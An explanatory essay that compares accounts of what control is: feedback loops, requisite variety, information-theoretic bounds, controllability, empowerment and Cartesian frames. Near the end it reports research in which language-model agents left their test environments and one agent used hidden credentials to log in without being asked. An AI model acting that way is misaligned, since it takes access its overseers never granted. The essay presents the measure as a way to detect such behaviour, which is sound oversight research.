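Powers warned that this algebra gives spurious answers for systems in which feedback strongly reinforces a disturbance. For example, if an electrician wires the heater backwards, G becomes −99 and the formula gives a room temperature of about 20.2°C, which looks excellent. But this equilibrium is unstable, because if the room warmed slightly, the heater would work harder and warm it further.

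Even a correctly wired heater can fail if it reacts too quickly. Suppose the room starts at 0°C and the heater supplies its full calculated output before the sensor registers any change. The first step adds 99 × 20 = 1,980 degrees, and the next applies about 194,000 degrees of cooling. Powers showed that such step-by-step calculations settle if the output moves only part of the way to its new value at each step. For this room the best fraction is 1/(1 + G), or one hundredth. The first step then adds 19.8 degrees, which brings the room straight to the temperature where the rule settles. At twice that fraction, the temperature would swing up and down forever. Kennaway's fifth condition must therefore cover the size and timing of an action as well as its direction.

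### Testing for a controlled variable

If control has this signature, researchers can look for it without opening the system up. Powers called his procedure the test for the controlled variable. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Guess which variable the system is controlling.
2. Find something that ought to change that variable, and work out how much it would change if nothing were controlling it.
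3. Apply this disturbance, gently and slowly enough for the system to cope with it.
4. Compare the result with the prediction. If the variable changes as much as predicted, the guess was probably wrong.
5. If it changes much less, look for something else that varies in just the way needed to cancel the disturbance. This is probably the system's action.
6. Find out what the system is sensing, since this may be something closely related to the variable in the original guess.

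In the heated room, a researcher would predict that a 10-degree rise in d should warm the room by 10 degrees, measure a rise of 0.1, and then find the heater doing less. Moving a candle around the room would help with the last step, because the candle affects the heater most when it is closest to the sensor.

*A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* describes a demonstration that needs only two rubber bands and a coin. The experimenter knots the bands together, puts a finger through one loop, and asks a participant to put a finger through the other and keep the knot over the coin. Whenever the experimenter pulls, the participant pulls the other way. The participant is responding to the knot, even though they seem to be copying the experimenter's hand. They do just as well when a large book hides the hand but leaves the knot in view.

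The test can also separate what people are trying to do from what they happen to do. A man walking down the street may be taking exercise, going for a newspaper or wearing out his shoes. If he turns down a lift, this suggests that he is out for exercise, since the lift would have disturbed that goal, but he might also refuse lifts from strangers.

### A tracking experiment

Powers turned the rubber-band demonstration into a computer task. A participant uses a mouse or similar handle to keep a cursor level with two target lines, while the computer pushes the cursor up and down with a varying disturbance. The participant sees the cursor but not the disturbance. In one run of about 30 seconds, reported in *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, the handle's movements mirrored the disturbance almost perfectly (a correlation of −0.996) but had little apparent relation to the cursor (0.179).

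In his 1978 experiments with a control stick and a bar of light on a screen, Powers estimated that the loop gain, which corresponds to G in the heated room, was typically at least 30 in size. The participants therefore cancelled about 97% of the disturbance.

In another version, the handle moves three cursors, but each has its own disturbance, so the participant can control only one and chooses which. The computer identifies the chosen cursor by picking the one with the *weakest* correlation with the handle. The two uncontrolled cursors typically correlate with the handle at 0.70 to 0.90, and the controlled one at about 0.10. The psychologist Richard Marken made a similar program that identifies the chosen object even when the participant moves it in a figure of eight.

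The participant chooses the reference value, which may differ from the one the experimenter has in mind. In the demonstration *Nature of Control*, a participant can choose to hold the cursor about 100 pixels from the target. The usual error score then suggests poor control, but a separate measure of stability shows good control.

Feedback models also reproduce people's movements in detail. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* reports a correlation of 0.986 between a model's tracking and a person's, though the person was the chapter's author. *Perceptual control models of pursuit manual tracking demonstrate individual specificity* provides better evidence. In that study, 20 adults each tracked a target in 45 one-minute trials, the last 15 a week after the others. Models fitted to a participant's earlier trials simulated that participant's later tracking more accurately than models fitted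 to other people's trials. But all the participants in these experiments were instructed to track something, so the results show that people can act as feedback controllers when asked to. They don't show that all behaviour is the control of perception. Powers cautioned against assuming that any given example of behaviour involves a control system.

### Causation without correlation

The odd correlations in the tracking task are not peculiar to people. Kennaway found the same pattern in a simulation of a very simple controller. Its output changed at a rate proportional to the error, the reference value stayed at zero, and the controlled variable was just the sum of the output and a smoothly varying random disturbance. In a run of 1,000 simulated seconds, he found these correlations:

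| Pair of variables | Causal connection | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Output and controlled variable | Direct, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and controlled variable | Direct | 0.043 |
| Output and disturbance | Only through the controlled variable | −0.999 |

He judged any correlation below about 0.05 to be indistinguishable from zero in runs of this kind. So two variables had a negligible correlation whenever one directly caused the other, and a nearly perfect correlation when neither did.

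Part of the explanation is mathematical. When the reference value is zero, the controlled variable is proportional to the output's rate of change. Kennaway proves that a quantity which varies but ends where it began has no correlation with its own rate of change. The output x rises as much as it falls while it is above its average, and likewise while it is below. The integral of x times its rate of change is half the difference between the final and initial values of x², which is zero if x returns to its starting point.

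The proportional heater's output, by contrast, has a correlation of −1 with the room's temperature when the dial is fixed and the instruments are perfect, since each extra 0.1°C in the room reduces the heating by 9.9 degrees. But measurement errors easily weaken this correlation. Suppose d varies with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, so that the room's temperature varies with a standard deviation of only 0.05. If a researcher's thermometer has random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the measured correlation between heating and temperature falls to about −0.1, while the correlation between heating and weather stays close to −1. A better controller leaves less variation in the controlled variable, so measurement errors hide that variation more easily.

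This is a problem for methods that infer causes from correlations. Many of them assume Faithfulness, which is roughly that there is no causation without correlation. The usual defence is that causally connected variables could be uncorrelated only if several effects happened to cancel exactly, which would be an extraordinary coincidence. But a control system works by cancelling the effects of disturbances, so the cancellation is not a coincidence. A researcher who trusted Faithfulness would conclude from the table that the disturbance and the output directly affect each other and that neither is causally connected to the controlled variable. Collecting more data would not correct this mistake. In the candle example, the same researcher might look for a device in the furnace that detects candles.

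Powers described a related mistake as a "behavioral illusion". When a bug crosses a bird's field of view, the bird turns its head just enough to keep the bug's image still on the retina. Powers argued that the precise relation between bug and head mostly reflects the geometry of vision, though an observer could easily take it for a fact about the bird's nervous system. Similarly, a heater with a gain of 99 supplies 0.99 units less heating for each degree the weather warms. Doubling the gain raises that figure only to 0.995, but if half the heat escapes up a chimney, it rises to 1.96. An observer who plots heating against weather therefore learns much more about the house than about the heater.

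Experiments don't automatically solve the problem, because a controller resists a researcher's attempts to change the variable it controls. Kennaway points out that the researcher must either overpower the controller, and so study it in an abnormal state, or become one more disturbance. Deliberately applying disturbances, as in Powers's test, works better. Kennaway's results come from theory and simulation, and he left open how badly the problem affects real data such as brain scans.

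### The marble in the bowl

A marble in a bowl is a problem for the feedback account because it nearly satisfies it. Near the bottom, the slope pushes the marble back with a force of roughly kx, where x is the marble's distance from the lowest point and k is the bowl's stiffness. A steady wind of force F moves the marble to x = F/k, which is a small distance if the bowl is steep. If someone slides the bowl a metre to the left, the marble ends up a metre to the left too. Its position therefore resists disturbances and follows what looks like a reference value, just as the room's temperature does.

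Kennaway wants to exclude the marble in a bowl, and also a nail, which he treats as a very stiff bowl. One difference he mentions is that a steady push leaves the marble permanently off-centre, while his simple controller eventually removes the whole error. This can't be what disqualifies the marble, because the proportional heater also leaves a permanent error, and so does another system in the same paper that Kennaway counts as a controller.

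His other reason is that a control system actively maintains its variable by drawing on an energy source. Rosenblueth and colleagues similarly distinguished active behaviour, in which the object itself supplies the energy, from passive behaviour. The energy of the nudge that lifts the marble up the side of the bowl also brings it back down, but a cold night doesn't supply the gas that the furnace burns.

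However, the energy condition wrongly excludes a float that opens a sluice gate as a pond fills. Heavy rain raises the water, which lifts the float, and the surplus runs out through the gate under its own weight. All the energy comes from the rain, which is the disturbance. Yet the system has everything on Kennaway's list: a water level, something that senses it, a level at which the gate closes, a range of gate positions, and a linkage that opens the gate further when the water is too high. A toilet cistern, which is a standard example of feedback control, works in much the same way.

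A definition that also requires a separate path for information, as MacKay's did in 1952, works better. If someone unhooks the float from the gate, the gate still lets water through but no longer regulates the level, whereas the marble has no such link to cut. But under this definition, whether something is a controller depends on how it works inside as well as on what it achieves. If two platforms stay equally steady in a rough sea, one on springs and the other on motors and sensors, only the second controls its position. Many engineers would accept this, but someone who cares only about keeping a telescope still may wonder why the difference matters.

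### Skilled action without feedback

The account also has trouble with actions that can't be corrected once started. Rosenblueth and colleagues observed that a snake's strike at a frog is probably too fast for signals from its eyes to reach its muscles in time to change the movement. They classed the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback, though they had also suggested that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. They seem to have reconciled the two claims by requiring only that signals from the goal direct the behaviour at some time. The snake does see the frog before it strikes, but this is different from sensing the effects of its own action, which is what feedback means in the heated room.

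Kennaway is stricter and says that control is impossible without sensing the variable itself. A second heater shows the reason for this view. It measures the outdoor temperature instead of the room's, calculates how cold the room would be without heating, and supplies the difference from 20°C. If its measurements and calculations are perfect, the room stays at exactly 20°C, slightly better than the feedback heater's 19.8°C. But if somebody then leaves a door open, the outdoor thermometer can't register the heat loss, so the room drops three degrees to 17°C and stays there. With the feedback heater, the room would have cooled by only 0.03°C. This is a strong argument that feedback makes control more robust, but it doesn't show that the second heater controlled nothing before the door opened.

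A defender of the feedback account can say that a gunner controls the angle of the barrel, by watching and adjusting it, and that the angle merely causes the shell to land where it does. A darts player can also correct the next throw after seeing where the last one went. These replies are reasonable, but they don't account for the fact that even a gunner with only one shell can choose a target, while a dice thrower can't. If control requires feedback, then neither of them controls where the shell or the dice land, and we need another word for what the gunner has.

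### Where do the reference values come from?

Benson-Tilsen rejected Kennaway's proposal for a different reason. He thought that the notion of control was fine but that it didn't answer his question about what gives a mind its direction. Kennaway replied that the mind's purposes determine its direction, and that these purposes are the reference values of its control systems. Benson-Tilsen answered that nobody can yet look at a mind and point to the comparator or the reference value. Even if that were possible, he would still want to know where the reference value and the language that expresses it come from.

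Kennaway's answer was Powers's theory that body and mind consist of a very large number of control systems arranged in levels. The output of a higher system sets the reference value of a lower one, and the lowest systems work the muscles and the body's chemistry. Fever is a fairly clear example of a changing reference value. At the start of a fever, people shiver and reach for blankets although they are already warmer than usual. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* attributes this to a higher system raising the reference value for body temperature, which leaves the body too cold by the new standard.

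The chapter also describes a test of the layered arrangement. A participant holds out an arm, and the experimenter rests a hand on top of hers. She has been told to drop her arm as soon as she feels a downward push. When the push comes, she briefly resists it, even though it moves her arm in the direction she wants. This makes sense if a lower system keeps holding the arm at the old position until a higher one changes the reference value. The result is weaker evidence for the eleven levels that Powers proposed, since two would be enough to produce it.

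Kennaway admitted that the upper levels are speculative and that nobody has even a conjecture about how the hierarchy forms as a person develops. His answer explains where most reference values come from, but not the ones at the top. Benson-Tilsen's objection therefore stands against the feedback account as a theory of minds. It seems much weaker as an objection to a definition of control, because we can tell that a thermostat is controlling the temperature without knowing who set the dial.

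The two men may also have been closer than their exchange suggests. Benson-Tilsen's post had a category of "cybernetic control", in which one element sets the criterion that another, mostly weaker, element applies. One of his examples was setting the target of a homeostat, which is what Powers's higher systems do to the lower ones. But he also wanted the word "control" to cover the machinery that two agents with completely different goals might share, as two thermostats set to 18°C and 22°C share a sensor and a rule. The feedback account can describe what the thermostats have in common, but under that account the rule doesn't control anything without a setting.

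Chin and colleagues say that being in control requires setting goals as well as achieving them, and that the goals must not be "a foregone conclusion". This rules out goals that would come about without any action, so humanity doesn't control the sunrise, even though people want the sun to rise and it reliably does. They also exclude success by luck, such as winning a lottery. A working control loop, which senses, decides and intervenes, is only one of their four requirements. The others are the ability to set and re-set goals, responses varied enough to deal with disturbances (an idea from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby), and enough agreement between the goals of the system's parts.

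Chin and colleagues' definition differs from the feedback account when a thermostat's dial jams. Suppose the dial sticks at 30°C in a house where nobody can reach the furnace or open a window. The thermostat may still hold the temperature at 30°C through every change in the weather, so on the feedback account the temperature is as well controlled as before. But Chin and colleagues would say that the people in the house have lost control of the temperature, because they can no longer change the target.

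## Can control be measured in bits?

Control exercised, which is how far a system narrows down what actually happens, is easy to confuse with capacity to control, which is how many different things it could make happen. In the case of the jammed dial, the jam reduces only the capacity of the people in the house, from log₂ 16 = 4 bits to zero if the dial had sixteen settings.

### Requisite variety

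Ross Ashby wanted to measure how much regulation a system achieves, and he thought the amount had an upper limit. He said so at the start of a chapter in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), which *Cybernetics • Requisite Variety • Selection 11* (2019) quotes. A small table is enough to derive the limit. Suppose a house faces six kinds of weather, and its heater has only two settings, off and on, with the on setting adding 6 degrees.

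| Weather | Temperature with heater off | Temperature with heater on |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing | 12°C | 18°C |
| Cold | 14°C | 20°C |
| Chilly | 16°C | 22°C |
| Mild | 18°C | 24°C |
| Warm | 20°C | 26°C |
| Hot | 22°C | 28°C |

The best policy is to run the heater in the three coldest kinds of weather, so that the house always ends up at 18, 20 or 22°C. No policy can produce fewer than three final temperatures. Each temperature appears at most once in each of the two columns, so it can result from at most two kinds of weather. Six kinds of weather must therefore lead to at least 6/2 = 3 temperatures.

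In general, D disturbances and R responses leave at least D/R outcomes, provided that no response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. In bits, the division becomes a subtraction. The heater's minimum is log₂ 6 − log₂ 2 = 2.58 − 1 = 1.58 bits, which is log₂ 3. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety, where "variety" means the number of distinct possibilities or its logarithm. *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives a version with an extra term:

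V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(E) is the variety left in the quantity being protected, V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, and V(R) is the variety of the regulator's responses. K is the variety that passive buffering removes. If thick walls merged the six kinds of weather into three indoor temperatures, K would be 1 bit, and a heater with two settings might then reduce the three temperatures to two.

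Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, objected that the law is a limited tautology, and that a wide class of phenomena contradicts it if we treat it as an empirical truth. The marble in the bowl looks like a counterexample. It comes to rest at the bottom from any of a thousand starting places, although nothing chooses between responses. The derivation fails here because the table has only one column, with the same outcome in all thousand rows. A defender can rescue the inequality by counting the bowl's slope as buffering and making K as large as necessary. But if we can always choose K to fit the result, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the law.

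The law also gives only a minimum. A heater that ran in the three warmest kinds of weather would have just as many responses, but it would leave six temperatures, ranging from 12 to 28°C. A controller has to match its responses to the disturbances, which takes information.

### What sensing is worth

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, worked out how much that information can achieve. They describe a system by its entropy, which is the average uncertainty about its state in bits, and ask how far a controller can reduce it. Their bound is

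reduction with sensing ≤ best reduction without sensing + I

where I is the mutual information between the system's initial state and the state of the controller after it has taken its measurement.

Their example is a controller that can either flip a single bit or leave it alone. Suppose the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Without a sensor, the controller can't reduce this uncertainty, because always flipping the bit only swaps the 0s and 1s. Flipping at random can even increase the uncertainty. If the bit were already 0 nine times out of ten, its entropy would be 0.47 bits, and randomly flipping it half of the time would raise this to 1 bit. But a controller with a sensor can flip the 1s and leave the 0s alone. The bit is then always 0, so one bit of information has removed one bit of entropy.

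The controller needs the information only because its actions are limited. If it had a third action that set the bit to 0 whatever its value, it could remove the whole bit of entropy without measuring the bit, much as the bowl reduces uncertainty about the marble's position without measuring it.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, also considered a faulty sensor. If the sensor gives the wrong reading one time in ten, the controller leaves the bit at 1 one time in ten. Entropy then falls by 0.53 bits, which equals the information the sensor supplies. A sensor that is always wrong reduces entropy as much as a perfect one, to zero, because the controller flips every 0 and leaves every 1 alone. The bit always ends up as 1, which is the wrong result for anyone who wanted a 0. Entropy depends on how predictable a result is and, unlike optimization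 power, does not depend on which results are better.

The bound is easy to misread, because the "best reduction without sensing" can be from a starting point other than the actual one. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be in any of four bins, so its position has 2 bits of entropy, and a controller can pull one of two levers.

| Ball starts in | Lever A sends it to | Lever B sends it to |
|---|---|---|
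| Bin 1 | Bin 1 | Bin 3 |
| Bin 2 | Bin 1 | Bin 4 |
| Bin 3 | Bin 3 | Bin 1 |
| Bin 4 | Bin 4 | Bin 1 |

Pulling either lever blind removes only half a bit. A sensor that reports whether the ball is in bins 1–2 or bins 3–4 provides 1 bit of information. The controller can then pull A in the first case and B in the second, so the ball always ends up in bin 1. This removes all 2 bits of entropy, so 1 bit of information has improved the result by 1.5 bits. The bound still holds because Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper uses the best blind reduction over *every possible* starting distribution. Lever A removes a full bit when the ball starts in bin 1 or bin 2 with equal probability.

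The same calculation works for temperature. Suppose a room's temperature could be anywhere in a 16-degree range, and a sensor reports which one-degree interval it is in. The sensor supplies 4 bits. A controller that shifts the temperature by the reported error leaves it somewhere in a one-degree range, reducing the uncertainty by 4 bits.

Random errors in the sensor make the best policy less obvious. Suppose the room's temperature varies around its target with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and the sensor's errors have a standard deviation of 1 degree. With normally distributed errors, the sensor supplies ½ log₂(1 + 4) = 1.16 bits. A controller that corrects the whole measured deviation removes only 1 bit, because it also adds the sensor's errors to the room's temperature. By Touchette and Lloyd's formula, it should correct 80% of the measured deviation, which removes the full 1.16 bits.

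A controller needs a continual supply of information to control a system that keeps generating uncertainty. If small differences in a chaotic system double at every step regardless of what the controller does, the controller must gather at least 1 bit per step to stop the uncertainty growing. Touchette and Lloyd simulated a controller that held such a system close to an unstable point from step 50 to step 150. The instability returned at once when they switched the controller off.

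Touchette and Lloyd say that being able to limit a system's entropy is necessary for control but not sufficient. For example, the front doors of ten houses can be open or shut in any of 1,024 combinations. An avalanche that reduces the houses to rubble removes up to 10 bits of entropy, but hardly anyone thinks it controlled the doors.

A natural response is to count only the entropy that a system removes by sensing. This gives the right answer for the thermostat, the avalanche and the marble. It also fits Touchette and Lloyd's point that measuring a system isn't enough to control it. A thermometer makes the person reading it less uncertain about the temperature, but the room varies as much as before. To control the temperature, a device has to make it less uncertain even to someone who hasn't seen the reading.

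However, this amended measure still gives the highest score to the controller whose sensor is always wrong. It also ignores the size of errors, since a room that is equally often at 18, 20 and 22°C has the same entropy as one equally often at 0, 20 and 40°C. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg extended Touchette and Lloyd's analysis to convex cost functions, which can make large errors count for more. But someone has to supply the cost function, so the measure then depends on what someone wants. Measuring the entropy removed also leaves out how many targets a gunner could have chosen, which distinguished the gunner from the dice thrower.

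### Two tanks and one tap

Control engineers' concept for capacity is controllability, which Rudolf Kalman developed around 1960. As Touchette and Lloyd summarise it, a system is controllable from a given state if, for every other state, at least one control input takes it there.

Take two leaky tanks with no pipe between them, and a tap that can fill or drain only the first. If x₁ and x₂ are the water levels and u is the flow through the tap, then

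dx₁/dt = −ax₁ + u

dx₂/dt = −bx₂

where a and b are the rates at which the tanks leak. Nothing that anyone does with the tap affects x₂, so the pair of tanks is not controllable, however precisely the tap controls the first tank.

Kalman's test gives the same answer in a form that also works for large systems. The tap's direct effect on the two levels is the column (1, 0). Applying the equations to this column gives (−a, 0). The two tanks are controllable only if these columns lie along different lines, and here both lie along the first tank's axis. Adding a pipe that carries water from the first tank to the second adds a term kx₁ to the second equation. The second column becomes (−a, k), which no longer lies along that axis. One tap can now bring the tanks to any pair of levels, ignoring practical limits such as the height of the rims.

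But the tap can hold the tanks only at levels where the second is k/b times the first, because that is where they settle under a steady flow. Controllability is therefore about reaching a state, not staying there as in the feedback account.

A controller can have full capacity to control a bit without exercising any control over it. Suppose the controller can only flip the bit or leave it alone. The bit is perfectly controllable, because from either state one action leads to 0 and the other leads to 1. But if the controller doesn't know the bit's state, it removes none of the bit's entropy.

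### Empowerment

Controllability in Kalman's sense is all or nothing. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed a measure of degree. Suppose an agent takes a sequence of n actions, A, and its sensor then gives a reading S. The agent's empowerment is

E = max I(A; S)

where the maximum is over all the probability distributions with which the agent might choose its actions. In other words, it is the most information that the agent's choice of actions could transmit to its own later sensor readings. Engineers call this the capacity of a channel. Klyubin and colleagues stress that it measures what the agent could do, not what it does. They also point out that it has a causal direction, which mutual information on its own lacks, because the calculation sets the actions from outside, as the measure of causal specificity does.

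*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that if every action has a definite result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can bring about. For example, an agent on a grid might sense its own position and be able to move north, south, east or west, or stay put. In the open, it can reach five positions with one action, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave it where it is, so it can reach only three positions and its empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

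Two actions in a row give 25 possible sequences, but many end in the same place. They lead to 13 positions in the open (3.70 bits) and 6 in the corner (2.58 bits). An agent that tries to maximize its empowerment will therefore leave the corner. Klyubin and colleagues sum this up as "keep your options open", other things being equal.

Empowerment counts only effects that the agent can sense. Klyubin and colleagues imagine a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives any result, this ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) describe empowerment as a measure of both an agent's control over its environment and its ability to sense that control. A gunner who goes blind after learning to aim may still hit the target, but has less empowerment if the only evidence of a hit is visual.

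Klyubin and colleagues gave a simulated agent a sensor with 16 possible readings, which roughly indicated the direction of a signal source. The agent made four jumps, and they had simulated evolution select up to ten kinds of jump for it, each covering no more than 4 cells in either direction. When the agent started at the source or 10 cells away, four kinds of jump were enough to produce every reading, for an empowerment of 4 bits. When it started 20 cells away, it couldn't reach the far side of the source in four jumps. It could produce at most seven readings, for an empowerment of 2.81 bits, and evolution kept only two or three kinds of jump. When the researchers allowed longer jumps, the agent could get 4 bits from all six starting places they tried.

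The number of bits also depends on how finely the sensor measures. A temperature can take infinitely many values, so a heater with a perfectly adjustable output and no noise would have infinite empowerment. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) avoids this by assuming noisy observations and actions of limited power. It also uses a "sensor" to select which parts of the future state matter to the agent. Empowerment figures for two machines are therefore comparable only if they are based on the same choices about noise, time and sensors.

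Empowerment also depends on whether the agent knows the starting state. An agent that knows the bit is 0, and can either flip it or leave it alone, has 1 bit of empowerment. If the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the agent doesn't know which, its empowerment is zero, because the final value is equally likely to be 0 or 1 after either action.

Empowerment handles the dice thrower better than feedback did. A gunner who can reliably hit any of eight targets, and see which one the shell has hit, has 3 bits of empowerment. A dice thrower gets the same spread of results whichever numbers they try for, so that choice gives no empowerment. But if every exact movement of the hand counted as a separate action, the thrower would have the full 5.2 bits of the hand's causal specificity. To exclude those bits, we have to count only actions that the agent can deliberately select. A thermostat's two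 actions are obvious from its wiring, but for people or animals this restriction brings back some of what Dennett meant by a want.

A more serious problem is that acting at random doesn't reduce a system's empowerment. In the open, an agent on the grid that chooses each move at random has 2.32 bits, the same as one heading for an exit, because empowerment is a maximum over ways of acting and doesn't depend on how the agent really acts. Using the agent's actual actions instead of the maximum makes things worse. If the agent chooses randomly between its five actions, the mutual information between action and result is the full 2.32 bits. If it always goes north, the mutual information is zero because its action never varies, so a purposeful and predictable agent would count as having less control than a random one.

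### Readiness for an unannounced goal

In *Testing an Integrative Framework for the Sense of Control*, Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz (2025) account for goals without specifying any, by defining a person's sense of control as readiness to collect rewards that nobody has announced yet. For each state the person might want to reach, they take the highest probability that any single action leads there, then combine these probabilities across all such states. A parameter ℓ determines whether the result gives more weight to states the person can certainly reach (ℓ above 1) or possibly reach (ℓ below 1).

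Suppose a coin will appear at random in one of the eight outer squares of a 3×3 room, and a player in the middle then gets one action. In the first room, the player has two actions, each of which always leads to one particular square. In the second, each of the two actions leads at random to one of four squares, and together they cover all eight. The player's chance of getting the coin is one in four in both rooms. Klyubin and colleagues' measure also gives both rooms 1 bit, because the square the player reaches always reveals which action the player took. But in the first room the player can be certain of getting the coin if it appears in one of the two reachable squares, and has no chance otherwise, while in the second the chance is one in four wherever it appears.

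Modirshanechi and colleagues asked 71 participants to choose between pairs of rooms in 132 trials, before knowing where the coin would be. The participants knew that the experimenter would then pick the best available action for them, so their own skill at choosing actions didn't matter. The new measure best explained the choices of 50 participants and predicted them with a normalized accuracy above 80%. A simple count of actions best explained the choices of another 17. Of the 50, about two-thirds preferred possible reachability and one-third preferred certainty.

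These findings are about which rooms people prefer when they want to collect gold, and they may not apply to every case in which people feel in control. But they suggest that people differ in how they trade breadth against reliability. If so, there may be no one correct way to put capacity on a single scale.

### Estimates for artificial agents

Researchers have begun to use empowerment in training and testing AI systems. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) uses the version that covers several actions in a row, because it measures control over more of the future than the single-action version does. Empowerment is hard to calculate for agents built on language models because there are far too many possible texts and web pages to count.

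Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, trained neural networks to estimate empowerment from records of agents' behaviour. They define "effective empowerment" as the mutual information between an agent's action and a later state, given the current state. This measure uses the way the agent actually acts, rather than the maximum over all possible ways of acting, so an agent that always did the same thing in the same state would score zero. Song and colleagues gave their agents many different goals, which made the actions vary. In small games where they could calculate the correct values directly, their estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with those values.

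The agents ran on models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o and o3. In a grid game with movable boxes, removing the instruction to reason step by step reduced effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, the same change reduced it from 0.29 to 0.09 bits. Agents with lower effective empowerment generally earned lower rewards.

On WebArena, a test in which agents use copies of real websites, the rank correlation between effective empowerment and reward was 0.83 to 0.94 in three of the four domains. The fourth, online shopping, showed no clear relationship, perhaps because the agents could navigate the site well enough but reasoned badly about prices. When Song and colleagues pooled all the results, the correlation was only 0.39, though this was still stronger than the correlations for measures that counted how many different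 states or actions occurred.

Some of the failures are what one would expect from a measure that ignores goals. Agents using Qwen, an open model, did badly on tasks in a copy of Reddit but still had fairly high scores. In 40% of their runs they left the test environment for outside websites, which gave them plenty of influence over what they saw next but didn't help with the task. In a simulated airline's customer service, three sizes of Qwen scored 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74, in the same order as their rewards. In a simulated shop, where they completed only 3–7% of tasks, the order was reversed. The smaller models invented various invalid commands, each of which produced its own error message, so their actions carried a lot of information about what came next.

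Song and colleagues also hid a username and password on a website, and an agent using GPT-4o found them and logged in during 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, while typing invalid ones scored −0.094. (True mutual information can't be negative on average, so the minus sign comes from the approximation.) The score was therefore higher when the agent gained access to much more of the site, although logging in earned no reward. This could help people notice when an agent acquires powers that nobody meant it to have.

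Song and colleagues acknowledge that having more options isn't always better, observing that one strong job offer can be worth more than several poor ones in a salary negotiation. A more extreme case is a prisoner who can walk to any of 64 paving stones in a locked yard, and so has 6 bits of empowerment over where to stand. If the guards chain the prisoner to the gate but hand over its key, empowerment falls to 1 bit, because the only choice left is whether the gate is open or shut. Yet the prisoner can now decide whether everyone else in the yard goes free.

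## Is control the power to secure an outcome whatever else happens?

The chained prisoner can make sure that the gate is open or that it stays shut, and nobody else has any say. Counting options misses this, but we could instead ask, for each fact, who has the power to settle it. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, built a definition of control on this idea in a series of posts that began with *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020).

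A Cartesian frame consists of a set of options for an agent, a set of options for its environment, and a table that gives the resulting world for each combination. The environment is whatever the agent doesn't choose, including what other people do. Garrabrant treats a fact as the set of all worlds in which it is true. If S is such a set, and a·e is the world that results from the agent's option a and the environment's option e, then:

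- The agent can *ensure* S if it has an option a for which a·e is in S for every e.
- The agent can *prevent* S if it has an option a for which a·e is outside S for every e.
- The agent *controls* S if it can both ensure S and prevent S.

Each row of the table is one of the agent's options. To ensure S, the agent needs a row that lies entirely inside S, and to prevent S, the agent needs a row that lies entirely outside it.

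### The light on the stairs

Suppose a staircase has one light and two switches, one at the bottom for Ann and one at the top for Bob. The light is on when both switches are up or both are down. Ann chooses the row and Bob, who is her environment, chooses the column.

| | Bob's switch up | Bob's switch down |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's switch up | w₁ (light on) | w₂ (light off) |
| Ann's switch down | w₃ (light off) | w₄ (light on) |

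Ann controls {w₁, w₂}, because one of her rows is exactly this set and the other lies entirely outside it. All this means is that she controls her own switch. In the same way, Bob's columns give him control of {w₁, w₃}. The light is on in {w₁, w₄}, and here each row and each column contains one world where it is on and one where it is off. So neither Ann nor Bob can ensure that the light is on, and neither can prevent it. Yet whenever one of them flips a switch, the light changes. They both influence the light and neither controls it. (If Bob's switch is equally likely to be up or down, the position of Ann's switch carries no information about the light, so here a measure in bits would agree.)

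If an alarm sounds only in w₁, when both switches are up, either person can prevent it but neither can ensure it. Each has a veto over the alarm, which is less than control but more than Ann has over the light.

Under this definition, two sides can never control the same fact, though both can influence it. If one of Ann's rows lies entirely inside S, every column contains a world in S where it crosses that row, so Bob can't prevent S. Garrabrant's *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (2020) presents this as a general trade-off between what an agent can ensure and what its environment can prevent.

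### What sensing adds

Ann can gain control of the light by finding out whether Bob's switch is up or down before she sets her own. She then has four options instead of two: up, down, the same as Bob's, and the opposite of Bob's. Choosing the same position leads to w₁ or w₄ and ensures that the light is on, while choosing the opposite prevents the light from being on. Garrabrant makes this point with the example of a person who sees the weather before leaving home. That person controls both whether they carry an umbrella and whether their choice matches the weather. Garrabrant doesn't treat "carry it" as a more basic option than "carry it if and only if it rains".

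Similarly, in the house with six kinds of weather and an on/off heater, there are only two options without a sensor, always off and always on. Neither ensures or prevents a temperature between 18 and 22°C. With a sensor, there are 2⁶ = 64 options, one for each way of assigning "on" or "off" to the six kinds of weather. Heating only in the three coldest kinds ensures a temperature in that range, and heating only in the three warmest prevents it. Whoever chooses among the 64 options therefore controls whether the temperature is between 18 and 22°C.

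Oddly, the thermostat doesn't meet this condition. It follows one rule, so it has one row, and a single row can't lie both inside and outside the same set. The thermostat ensures a comfortable temperature but can't prevent one, whereas an electrician who could wire it backwards can. We could give the thermostat more rows by treating all 64 rules as ways it might have been, but then it is hard to see why the avalanche shouldn't get a row for every path it might have taken. The dice thrower raises the same difficulty here as for empowerment, since the thrower controls every number if the rows are exact movements of the hand, but none if they are numbers to try for.

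Garrabrant openly takes an agent's freedom to choose as his starting point and leaves what the agent actually does to be added later. His definition therefore helps us work out what an agent with known options controls, but not which things have options.

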